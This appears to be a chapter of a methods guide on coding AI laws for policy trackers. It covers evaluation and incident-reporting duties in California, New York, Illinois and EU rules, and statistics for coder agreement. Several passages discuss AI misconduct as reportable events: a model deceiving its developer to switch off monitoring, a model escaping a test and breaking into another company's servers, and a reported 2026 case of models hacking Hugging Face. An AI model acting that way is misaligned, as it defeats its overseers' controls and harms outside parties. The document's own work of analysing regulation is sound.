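Each value in the table, and each code built from several fields, needs an entry in the codebook. A good entry has a definition, rules for what counts and what doesn't, a clear example, a near miss (a text that almost qualifies) and an instruction for doubtful cases. An entry for evaluation mandates might read as follows.

| Part | Text of the entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | A binding duty on a named actor to test or assess an AI model or system. |
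| Counts | Safety tests, bias audits and impact assessments of a model or system. Bans on releasing or using one that nobody has tested. |
| Does not count | Findings, safe harbours, powers to write testing rules, and audits that cover only a company's paperwork. |
| Example | "A developer shall test each covered model for dangerous capabilities before release." |
| Near miss | "A developer shall provide any test results to the attorney general on request." This requires the company to hand over results, but not to run tests. |
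| If unsure | Mark "unclear", copy the words that cause the doubt and send the case to the legal reviewer. |

The near miss is probably the most useful part, because it shows coders where the category stops, which easy examples don't. It should differ from a true example in one respect, so that coders can see which feature decides the case. Schwab and colleagues do this for provisions about public bodies. The words "a Coordination Centre is established" don't count as risk assessment because they only create a body, whereas an instruction to maintain a register of AI risks counts because it gives a body an assessment to carry out.

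Keywords help coders find relevant passages, but they don't replace the rules. AGORA's keyword list for its "Evaluation" code includes "measure" and "monitor", but legislators also use "measure" to mean a step or a bill. Similarly, a requirement to monitor employees isn't about testing AI.

The codebook's instruction for doubtful cases affects the totals. If coders answer "no" whenever they are unsure, the tracker will undercount, and if they answer "yes", it will overcount. With an "unclear" value, a tracker that has 40 definite mandates and six doubtful ones can report a range of 40 to 46 until a reviewer settles them. AGORA's annotators refer hard cases to the project's leaders and keep a searchable record of past questions and answers. Schwab and colleagues sent doubtful documents to a team leader and a supervisor, then clarified the rule to cover similar cases. They conclude that no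 document was included or excluded through a judgement call. Writing the rule still required judgement, but others can apply a written rule consistently and challenge it.

### Two definitions of evaluation

AGORA's 77 codes fall into five groups: the risks a document governs, the harms it tries to prevent, the strategies it uses, the incentives it offers for compliance and the sectors it covers. One of the strategies is "evaluation", which Arnold and colleagues define as "requiring, encouraging, etc. the systematic evaluation of AI systems", or of larger systems and processes with AI built into them. Annotators apply this code only to operative text.

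Schwab and colleagues use a narrower test. A provision must direct an identified actor to measure or check something and identify what that actor measures. The table applies both definitions to some invented provisions.

| Provision | AGORA | Schwab and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires developers to test models for biological-weapons risks | counts | counts |
| Official guidance says developers should run the same test | counts | counts, with "should" in another field |
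| A law offers a safe harbour to companies that test their models | counts | probably doesn't count |
| A law requires AI developers to have an annual audit, but doesn't say what the auditor examines | probably counts | doesn't count |
| A law tells a minister to set performance metrics for AI | counts | probably doesn't count |

The last row resembles AGORA's own example for the code, in which the Secretary of Defense must set objectives and metrics for adopting AI. That text concerns evaluation, so a researcher searching the archive by topic would want to find it, even though it doesn't require anyone to test an AI system.

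Neither code gives an accurate count of evaluation mandates, because both include guidance and the stricter one excludes a compulsory audit if the law doesn't say what the auditor examines. That exclusion is defensible, since a company could satisfy such a law with an audit of almost anything. But it also means that a government with a vague audit law is coded the same in this category as one with no audit law.

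Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation, and the extra fields in their study let a reader narrow that count. Six of the provisions are in binding law, four of those six impose some form of evaluation on someone, and two of those four apply to the company that built the model. Citing all 136 as evaluation duties on AI developers would overstate the number by a factor of 68. The 136 also include 23 that set up bodies or programmes, such as safety institutes and testing programmes, without imposing an evaluation on anyone. Including them seems to conflict with the rule that a provision must direct someone to measure or check.

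### Which incidents count

For incident reporting, Schwab and colleagues use a threshold from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The reported event must involve death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, serious violations of human rights or certain legal protections, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Close calls don't count. The invented bill has three incident-reporting duties, one of which requires an employer whose hiring software fails a bias test to tell the developer. That duty would not count under the OECD threshold, because the test may have caught the problem before the software rejected anyone.

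Other definitions include near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents as events that "cause or nearly cause harm". *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a review of proposals for reducing AI risk, has an "Incident Reporting" category that covers near misses, security breaches and the sharing of intelligence about threats.

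A high threshold keeps minor faults out of the data and gives twenty jurisdictions a common standard. For AI safety, however, it leaves out some of the most useful reports. A regulator would want to know about a model that tried to disable its monitoring and failed, even though it harmed nobody. Schwab and colleagues write that no instrument in their sample imposes a binding duty to report a near miss. This may be true, but the threshold would keep such a duty out of the dataset, as their limitations section acknowledges.

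A tracker can record every duty to report an event and add a field for how much harm the trigger requires, with the values "serious harm", "any harm", "close call" and "dangerous condition found". Users who prefer the OECD threshold can then select "serious harm", and everyone else can see which duties that threshold excludes.

### One broad code or several narrow ones

Broad codes are quicker to apply, and coders usually find them easier to agree on, but splitting them later requires rereading the laws. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) has a single column for explaining AI decisions to people and for disclosing AI incidents, on the grounds that both are duties to notify someone after the fact. That is reasonable for a one-page chart, but the column can't be used to count incident-reporting duties, because a mark could mean that a bank must explain why it refused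 a loan. The chart is more precise in other respects. Each mark is a number that shows whether the duty falls on deployers, developers or distributors, and a separate letter gives the type of AI the bill covers.

Codes can also be too narrow. Schwab and colleagues distinguish 16 ways of evaluating a model or checking claims about it. Only two of their 136 provisions mention human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a user could already do, and only four mention tests of whether people can stop or override a system. With numbers this small, a single coding mistake can halve or double a count. The great majority of provisions name a method without saying what counts as passing, so a fine distinction between methods may reflect little more than the drafter's choice of words. Saeri and colleagues found that documents use terms such as "red teaming" (broadly, attacking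 a system to find its weaknesses) for different actions by different people.

A good compromise is to ask narrow questions about who must do what, keep the list of actions short and copy the name of the method from the law. Software can then build the broad codes from the answers. It would mark a record as an evaluation mandate if the action is "test or assess", the object is a model or system, the wording is "must" or "must not unless", and the legal force is "binding law". Someone who wants only duties on developers can add a condition without recoding the law. This approach takes more work at the start, so coders should first ask whether a section imposes a duty and fill in the other fields only if it does.

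### Starting from theory or from the texts

Codes can come from a theory of what matters or from reading the laws to see what is in them. Schwab and colleagues started mostly from theory. Their four areas follow a sequence from assessing risks to reporting harm, and their definitions draw on the EU's AI Act, the OECD and a G7 process. This makes the jurisdictions comparable and shows which steps are missing, but it also favours the sources of the theory. The EU covers the framework most completely, and Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that this partly reflects where the framework came from. They also tested their choice to include 12 documents that qualified only because they define a narrower class such as generative AI, and their main findings held without them.

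Codes drawn from a set of texts suit those texts but may suit others badly. Saeri and colleagues grouped proposals from four documents, then revised the groups three times as they applied them to new material. The final 23 categories cover 815 of 831 proposals, or 98%. That is a good fit, but the 831 include the proposals that shaped the categories. Only ten came from a bill, California's SB 1047, so the figure doesn't show that the categories would suit a set of statutes.

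AGORA combines the two approaches. Its risk codes come from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and its team developed the strategy codes during the first months of annotation. Of the first 168 documents the team finished, 140 were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. Such laws often instruct federal agencies, which may explain why the example for "Evaluation" is about the Secretary of Defense.

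Theory can supply the fields for legal duties, since every duty has someone who bears it and something they must do. The allowed values should come from the laws. A team might draft the values from 20 varied statutes, then code 200 duties from other statutes. If 30 of the 200 actions are coded "other", the coders should read those 30 to see whether several of them need the same missing value. If only four are coded "other", the list is probably good enough, and adding values for single cases would make it harder to use.

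## Worked example: coding evaluation and incident reporting in three laws

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has applied to developers of the most powerful AI models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, and Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, both take effect on January 1, 2027. SB 315 is the hardest of the four to code using the codebook's definition of evaluation. The state laws share most of their wording, so the important differences between them are in a few phrases.

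The SB 53 codes below follow the text enacted in September 2025, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. California has since passed an auditing law, SB 813, but it only adds a new chapter elsewhere in California's statutes (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). The New York codes follow the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois codes follow the signed act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

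All three states define a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates. The EU's duties apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

### Testing, publishing and showing compliance

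For evaluation, a coder should ask whether each law requires the developer to test its models, whether it requires the developer to publish how it tests them, and whether it makes testing a way to show compliance with another duty.

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. A company that never tests its model breaks the law, regardless of what it publishes. The coder therefore records that the developer must test or assess a model.

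The EU also has a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), whose safety and security chapter makes testing a way to show compliance. Article 55(2) of the Act lets providers rely on an approved code to show that they meet their duties, and providers that don't must show the European Commission another adequate means of compliance. The chapter is more demanding than the Act. Measure 3.2 commits signatories to state-of-the-art evaluations of a model's capabilities and propensities, and Appendix 3.5 commits them to bring in qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Coders should enter these commitments as "must" in the wording field and "guidance" in the legal force field. If they entered them as binding law, the EU would appear to have two evaluation mandates, and outside evaluators would look compulsory for everyone.

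California's SB 53 mainly orders developers to publish information, and no sentence in it directly orders anyone to test a model. Section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, such as assessing whether a model has dangerous capabilities and using third parties to assess risk. When the developer releases a new model, § 22757.12(c)(2) requires it to publish summaries of the risk assessments it conducted under the framework, their results and how far third parties were involved.

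Suppose one developer's framework promises tests for biological-weapons capabilities before every release, and the developer then skips them. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million under § 22757.15 because the developer failed to comply with its own framework. A second developer's framework provides only for a committee that reviews published research on similar models. If that is enough to count as a framework, the second developer can release an untested model without breaking SB 53. The first developer can also drop its promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Either developer would breach Article 55 if it failed to evaluate its model.

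New York's § 1421 copies California's provision, except that the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, where California has "approaches". The codes here treat the two laws alike. A lawyer might argue that a company can't describe how it handles assessments unless it carries some out, but that reads a lot into one verb.

### Three states, one state or none

Whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act count as evaluation laws depends on how strictly the codebook defines evaluation. The best argument for the broad reading is that section 22757.11(g) of SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A company with no protocol for assessing risk therefore has no framework, so some kind of assessment looks compulsory even though the company chooses the method. AGORA's summary lists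 "assess catastrophic risks" among SB 53's requirements, though a second editor has not yet checked it. There is also a practical argument, because the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which favours mandated transparency, credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments, and most developers' commitments include testing.

On the strict reading, a desk review is an assessment but not a test, and a duty whose content the company writes is different from one the legislature writes. The legislative history also supports this reading. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) set out proposals to make independent safety testing mandatory, which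 would be redundant if SB 53 already required it. The proposals are weaker evidence about whether SB 53 requires companies to do their own testing.

The strict reading is better for a code called "evaluation mandate", because people will quote the total as the number of laws that require testing. But a plain "no" would omit the fact that a company can face a fine for skipping a test it promised, so coders should record that separately, with a code such as "must follow its own published plan".

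Illinois is harder to code. Section 10(a) of SB 315 repeats California's framework duty, and § 10(d) adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, both starting in 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with § 10 and assess its internal controls in detail. Because complying with § 10 includes following the framework, the auditor would have to check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, but does not have to test the model.

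The codebook entry for evaluation mandates excludes audits that cover only a company's paperwork. The audit in Illinois's SB 315 also covers conduct, so this wording doesn't settle whether it counts. Excluding any audit of the organisation itself would be clearer, and SB 315 would then have no evaluation mandate.

Digital Policy Alert, the tracker that gave two labels to one Colorado vote, also has two entries for the Illinois act. *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* labels the audit a "testing requirement", while *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts the same law under a second heading. "Organisational requirement" describes the audit more accurately, but filtering the tracker for testing requirements will return the Illinois act.

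Of the two published definitions of evaluation in the previous section, AGORA's broad one covers all four laws. Schwab and colleagues use a stricter one, under which a provision must direct someone to check something and identify what to check. It clearly covers Article 55 and probably the Illinois audit. The codebook's evaluation mandate, with the change above, covers only Article 55. The number of American states that require evaluation of frontier models is therefore three, one or none, depending on the definition.

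Coders could easily misapply the "must not unless" value to California's auditing laws of September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), AB 1405 bars unregistered people from conducting "covered AI audits" from 2029. Unlike a ban on using unaudited hiring software, this rule regulates only who may carry out an audit and does not require any developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Coders who relied on the governor's press release would read that these organisations can assess models "for safety and risk", but both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

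### Comparing the incident rules

The three state laws require reports of a "critical safety incident" and define it in the same four parts:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
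- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The EU uses the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines by its consequences.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 and code of practice |
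|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | § 22757.13(c) | § 1422(3) | § 15(c) | Article 55(1)(c); Measure 9.3 of the code |
| Triggering event | critical safety incident | critical safety incident | critical safety incident | death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
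| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code, depending on the event |
| Deadline if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | no separate rule |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | an office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | the EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
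| Who must report | every frontier developer | every frontier developer | every frontier developer | providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only (§ 22757.15) | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only (§ 1427) | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only (§ 25) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |

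All four get a "yes" under a single "requires incident reporting" code, which hides that California allows five times as long to report as New York or Illinois. The gap can be wider because the reporting periods start at different moments. Suppose a developer has good reason to suspect an incident on a Monday and confirms it ten days later. If "discovering" an incident means confirming it, California's deadline falls on day 25, while New York's and Illinois's fall on day three.

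The penalties differ even more. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU and up to $1 million per violation in California. A frontier developer below the states' revenue threshold, such as a well-funded start-up with few sales, has the same duty to report as a large developer, but the penalty sections name only large developers. A coder should record that the duty covers all frontier developers and enter the penalty separately by developer size: "fine" for large developers and "none stated" for the rest.

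Some provisions mention incidents without creating an incident-reporting duty. SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first one as due on January 1, 2027. A keyword search would flag this provision, but it doesn't count because a public body produces the summary, and does so on a fixed schedule rather than in response to an incident. The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk assessments that large developers must send the state don't count either.

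### Near misses and harms that add up

The laws also cover different events. The table applies them to five invented events, assuming in the EU column that the provider has signed the code.

| Event | Three state laws | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | no report | report within 5 days |
| A model escapes a test and breaks into another company's servers, and nobody is hurt | probably no report | report within 5 days, if the breach is serious |
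| In ordinary use, a model deceives its developer in order to switch off its monitoring, and does no harm | report, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | no report |
| A chatbot recommends a wrong dose of medicine and one user dies | probably no report | report within 10 days |
| Hiring tools built on one model reject qualified women slightly more often at 1,000 employers | no report | possibly a report within 15 days |

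The state laws cover only one kind of near miss, deception of the developer, and the EU rules do not require it to be reported. A coder using a single "covers near misses" code would mark the three states "yes", which would overstate their coverage because stolen weights and a break-in at another company are also near misses.

The second event in the table resembles a real one from 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), probably because three of its four incident categories require injury or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its own developer, not one that attacks an outsider. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin,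 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The governor's November proposals include wider incident reporting. Until legislators pass them, a tracker should list them as proposals and leave the SB 53 record unchanged.

The EU's code of practice mentions near misses but doesn't require a report each time one happens. Under Measure 9.2, a signatory that reports a serious incident must include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as aggregate data on near misses. Under Measure 7.6, a near miss can also be a reason for a signatory to update the report it gives the AI Office on a model's risks. A regulator may therefore learn of a near miss through another document, and coders should note this without marking an incident-reporting duty.

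Some harms are serious only when added together. The states' definition of catastrophic risk refers to damage "arising from a single incident", so 60 unconnected failures costing $20 million each don't meet the $1 billion threshold, though they total $1.2 billion. The EU Act doesn't contain that phrase, but each incident has to be serious, and the code lets signatories combine reports only for similar incidents that already qualify. Discrimination may be an exception. A tool that rejects women slightly too often may not provably harm any single applicant, but the pattern can break equality law, and a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights is one of the EU's triggers. A codebook should have a field for whether small events count together, and the EU should be coded "unclear".

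SB 53 could also mislead coders because it defines "critical safety incident" twice. The second definition, in § 1107(c) of the Labor Code, also counts tampering with weights that causes only "damage to, or loss of, property". It helps determine which employees get whistleblower protection and does not affect what companies must report. A coder who used this definition by mistake would record the theft in the first row of the table as a reportable event, because the law counts intangible property as property.

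### How the RAISE Act's codes changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. As part of a deal with Hochul, legislators then passed an amending bill, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

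| Field | Text passed in June 2025 (S. 6953-B) | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | every frontier developer |
| Evaluation | publish a safety protocol that describes testing procedures; keep test records that let others repeat the tests; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | follow and publish a framework; publish summaries of risk assessments |
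| Reportable events without harm | a model acting on its own; theft or escape of weights; critical failure of controls; unauthorised use (each only if it shows increased risk of critical harm) | deception of the developer, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Recipient | attorney general and homeland security division | office in the Department of Financial Services |
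| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Yes-or-no codes for evaluation and incident reporting would be the same for both texts, even though the amendments removed three of the four kinds of near miss, cut the maximum fine by 90%, and extended the reporting duty to smaller developers. Under the June text, OpenAI would probably have had to report an event like the Hugging Face hack, because the models acted on their own and broke through controls.

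The June text comes closer than the amended text to requiring tests. Its ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk doesn't mention them, but it is hard to comply without finding out how risky a model is. A careful coder might mark evaluation as "unclear". The amended text has no such ban, so the code becomes "no".

Summaries of a law go out of date just as bill texts do. Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, wrote four days after the signing that the law targeted only the largest developers, but its incident reporting requirement is no longer limited to them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final law lacks the third-party audit and whistleblower provisions of earlier drafts.

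### The completed codes

The evaluation rows describe the provision in each law that comes closest to a testing duty. The incident rows leave out the deadlines, recipients and fines given above.

| Field | California | New York, amended | Illinois | EU Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation** | § 22757.12(a) | § 1421(1) | § 10(a), (d) | Article 55(1)(a) |
| Who must act | developer (large) | developer (large) | developer (large) | developer |
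| Wording | must | must | must | must |
| Action | other: follow and publish a framework | other: follow and publish a framework | other: follow and publish a framework, hire an auditor | test or assess |
| Object | organisation | organisation | organisation | model |
| Trigger | always | always | always; audit at intervals | always |
| Deadline | none stated | none stated | none stated; audit every year | none stated |
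| Recipient | public | public | public; audit report also to two state offices | none |
| Exemptions | by size; conflicting federal contracts | by size; university research | by size | by use: research-only models |
| Penalty | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| Legal force | binding, in force | binding, from January 2027 | binding, from January 2028 | binding, in force |
| Evaluation, broad code | yes | yes | yes | yes |
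| Evaluation mandate | no | no | no | yes |
| Must follow its own published plan | yes | yes | yes | not applicable |
| **Incident reporting** | § 22757.13(c) | § 1422(3) | § 15(c) | Article 55(1)(c) |
| Number of duties | 2 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Exemptions | compliance with an approved federal rule; conflicting federal contracts | compliance with an approved federal rule; university research | compliance with an approved federal rule | by use: research-only models |
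| Legal force | binding, in force | binding, from January 2027 | binding, from January 2027 | binding, in force |
| Near misses | deception only | deception only | deception only | no |
| Small events count together | no | no | no | unclear |
| Requires incident reporting | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The exemption for federal contracts is easy to miss because it is in section 5 of SB 53, outside the code sections that contain the duties. The Illinois dates are also easy to misread. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date, with many duties starting in 2028. But § 10(c), on publishing summaries of risk assessments, has no later date. On a literal reading, a large developer must publish summaries in 2027 of assessments made under a framework that the law doesn't yet require.

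Two careful coders could still differ on these points:

- Does a duty to implement protocols that "assess" risk amount to a duty to assess each model? The table assumes not.
- Does the Illinois auditor evaluate the company or, by checking its tests, the model as well?
- When a catastrophic risk materialises, is any resulting harm reportable, or only harm above the 50-person or $1 billion line?
- Must a model succeed in subverting its developer's controls before the developer has to report it, or is a deceptive attempt enough?
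- If a model deceives its developer during a hacking test, is that a test "designed to elicit this behavior"?
- Is one report sent to two offices one duty or two? This decides the count for Illinois and the EU.
- Do the five-day reports on cybersecurity breaches in the EU's code reflect a duty in the Act, whose definition of a serious incident doesn't mention such breaches, or do they go beyond it?

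## Training coders and measuring their agreement

Careful coders can follow the same codebook and still disagree, for example about whether the auditor in Illinois's SB 315 evaluates the company or the model. A team measures how often they disagree by having them code the same provisions separately and comparing their answers. The results help the team find rules that need rewriting while the codebook is still a draft. Publishing the results with the tracker also lets users see how much the codes depend on who assigned them.

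### From pilot to production

A team can train its coders and test the codebook in six steps.

1. Two or three coders try the draft codebook on about 30 varied provisions and talk as they go. The aim is to find entries that don't work.
2. The coders then label a larger sample, perhaps 200 provisions, without seeing each other's answers. Each of them reads the same text, including the definitions and exemptions that affect a provision.
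3. The team calculates agreement for each code, and only then meets to discuss the disagreements. For each one, it records whether someone slipped, the codebook was unclear or the law is ambiguous.
4. The team rewrites the unclear rules and decides how coders should treat ambiguous laws, for example by marking them "unclear".
5. The coders independently label a fresh sample. If they agree well enough, the team publishes this result. Otherwise it goes back to discussion and revision, then draws another new sample.
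6. In production, one person codes each provision, and a second person independently codes a random tenth of them. The coders don't know which tenth. Every few months they also recode some of their own earlier provisions without looking at the old answers.

The team has to calculate agreement before the coders meet to settle their disagreements. Suppose two coders agree on 190 of 200 provisions and then settle the other ten. They now agree on all 200, but they would have reached the same total with a much worse codebook, after settling more disagreements. The settled codes may well be better than either coder's originals, but 100% agreement doesn't show how often a newcomer with the same codebook would reach the same codes. Coders also sometimes give way to whoever is more senior or more stubborn. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media,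 reports how often two annotators agreed before they resolved their differences, and uses the settled answers only as the standard for judging a model.

The fifth step needs a fresh sample because a second test on the same provisions would mostly measure memory. The coders remember the hard cases, and the team wrote the new rules to fit them.

*Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023) describes a team in which four upper-year law students sorted paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions by how the judges interpreted statutes. A paragraph was "formal" if the judge applied a rule more or less mechanically, "grand" if the judge weighed social, political or economic consequences, and "none" if the judge did neither. Each week during the spring 2023 semester, the team calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 when coders agree perfectly and around 0 when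 they agree only as much as they would by chance. The students discussed the paragraphs they disagreed about most, and the team revised the codebook.

Between the fourth and fifth weeks, the students received a decision chart that replaced the single choice among three labels with a series of questions. They first asked whether the paragraph interpreted a statute and, if so, which style it used. Agreement rose afterward. Splitting "requires incident reporting" into separate fields for the actor, the action and the trigger applies the same idea.

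The study can't show how much of the rise came from the chart, because all four students got it at the same time, after a month of practice and several revisions of the codebook, either of which could also have raised agreement. A tracker team could test the chart's effect by giving it to only half its coders. Even with the chart, the final alpha was only 0.63, which Thalken and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of the task and to paragraphs that are ambiguous out of context. They left paragraphs coded before agreement was acceptable out of their dataset of 2,748. For the same reason, a tracker team should recode anything it labelled during training.

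The students could mark any label "low confidence", and they did so for 11.2% of "formal" paragraphs but only 1.7% of "none" paragraphs. These marks are easy to collect and show which definition to work on next.

### One set of answers, six statistics

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 200 provisions is an evaluation mandate. Both say yes on 6, only the first says yes on 6, only the second says yes on 4, and both say no on the other 184. In the table, these four counts are a, b, c and d, and the total is n. The first coder says yes to 6% of the provisions (p₁ = 0.06) and the second to 5% (p₂ = 0.05), so the average, p, is 0.055.

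| Statistic | Agreement expected by chance (E) | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement (A) | ignored | (a + d) ÷ n | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.896 | (A − E) ÷ (1 − E) | 0.52 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − 2p(1 − p) × 2n ÷ (2n − 1) = 0.896 | (A − E) ÷ (1 − E) | 0.52 |
| G index | 0.5 | (A − E) ÷ (1 − E), which equals 2A − 1 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) = 0.104 | (A − E) ÷ (1 − E) | 0.94 |
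| Agreement on yes cases | ignored | 2a ÷ (2a + b + c) | 0.55 |

Percent agreement of 0.95 is less impressive when a code is rare, because coders would often agree by chance. If the first coder picked 12 of the 200 provisions at random and the second picked 10, they would still agree on about 89.6% of the 200, since both would mark the code absent from nearly every provision.

Kappa, alpha, G and AC1 all try to allow for this. Each divides the gap between the observed agreement and a baseline by the largest possible gap. They differ only in the baseline. Kappa assumes that each coder says yes at random, at that coder's own rate. Alpha pools the two coders' rates and adds a small correction for sample size, which hardly matters with 200 provisions. The table gives alpha's formula for two coders and yes-or-no answers, but other versions handle more coders, missing answers and ordered scales.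 The G index, which some studies call PABAK or the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, assumes that each coder says yes at random half the time.

Agreement on yes cases, which many papers call positive agreement, ignores the provisions that neither coder marked yes. Of the two coders' 22 yes answers, 12 were on provisions where the other coder also said yes.

So the same answers yield 0.52 or 0.94, depending on the statistic. Real studies produce similar gaps. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied the #Keep4o online backlash by having two coders apply ten yes-or-no codes to 1,482 posts. On average, they agreed 94.9% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.93 and a kappa and alpha of about 0.51. The study uses AC1 as its main measure of agreement.

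### The dispute over AC1

Specialists disagree on how to estimate chance agreement, and even on whether the estimate should depend on the number of categories, how unevenly coders use them or how hard the task is (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022, *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*).

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced AC1 for cases like this one. Two raters assess 125 people for a trait. Both say it is present in 118 people, and they disagree about the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, yet Scott's pi, which is alpha without the sample-size correction, is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Gwet attributes this to pi and kappa treating every answer as a possible guess, when raters usually know the answer and guess only in a few cases.

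AC1 therefore estimates how often coders guess, based on the assumption that a more even split between yes and no is a sign of more guessing. In the example of 200 provisions, the estimated chance that a coder guesses is 4p(1 − p), or about 21%. Two coders agree half the time when at least one of them guesses at random, so the expected chance agreement is half that estimate, or 0.104.

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, objected that AC1 doesn't really correct for chance. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, answered that the baseline in pi represents chance only if all ratings are independent, which is unrealistic. They also pointed out that coders should guess more when a task is harder. In their tests, AC1's estimate of chance agreement rose with difficulty and alpha's fell.

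Vach and Gerke (2023) argue against replacing kappa with AC1 in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. AC1 compares the observed agreement with 2p(1 − p), which is the probability that two independent coders who each answer yes at rate p will disagree. If percent agreement stays the same while a code gets rarer, AC1 goes up, although agreement has become easier to reach by chance. They also reject Gwet's evidence that AC1 is less biased than kappa, because Gwet measured bias against a "true" value that comes from the same theory as AC1.

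The next table shows what this means for a tracker. It varies the counts in the example.

| Case | Both yes | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Percent agreement | Kappa | G | AC1 | Agreement on yes cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 6 | 4 | 184 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| No yes in common | 0 | 12 | 10 | 178 | 0.89 | −0.06 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0 |
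| About half are yes | 95 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 150 easy provisions removed | 6 | 6 | 4 | 34 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

When about half the answers are yes, the statistics barely differ, so the choice between them doesn't matter. The row with no yes in common is worrying because the two coders never agree that a provision is an evaluation mandate, yet their AC1 is 0.88.

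Gwet is right that coders don't guess on most provisions. A section that sets a start date, for example, is plainly not an evaluation mandate. But agreeing on provisions that take no skill to code is no evidence of skill, and AC1 gives the coders credit for all 184 provisions that none of them marked. Almost all the sample's evidence about the code comes from the 16 provisions that at least one coder marked, and the coders agreed on only six of those.

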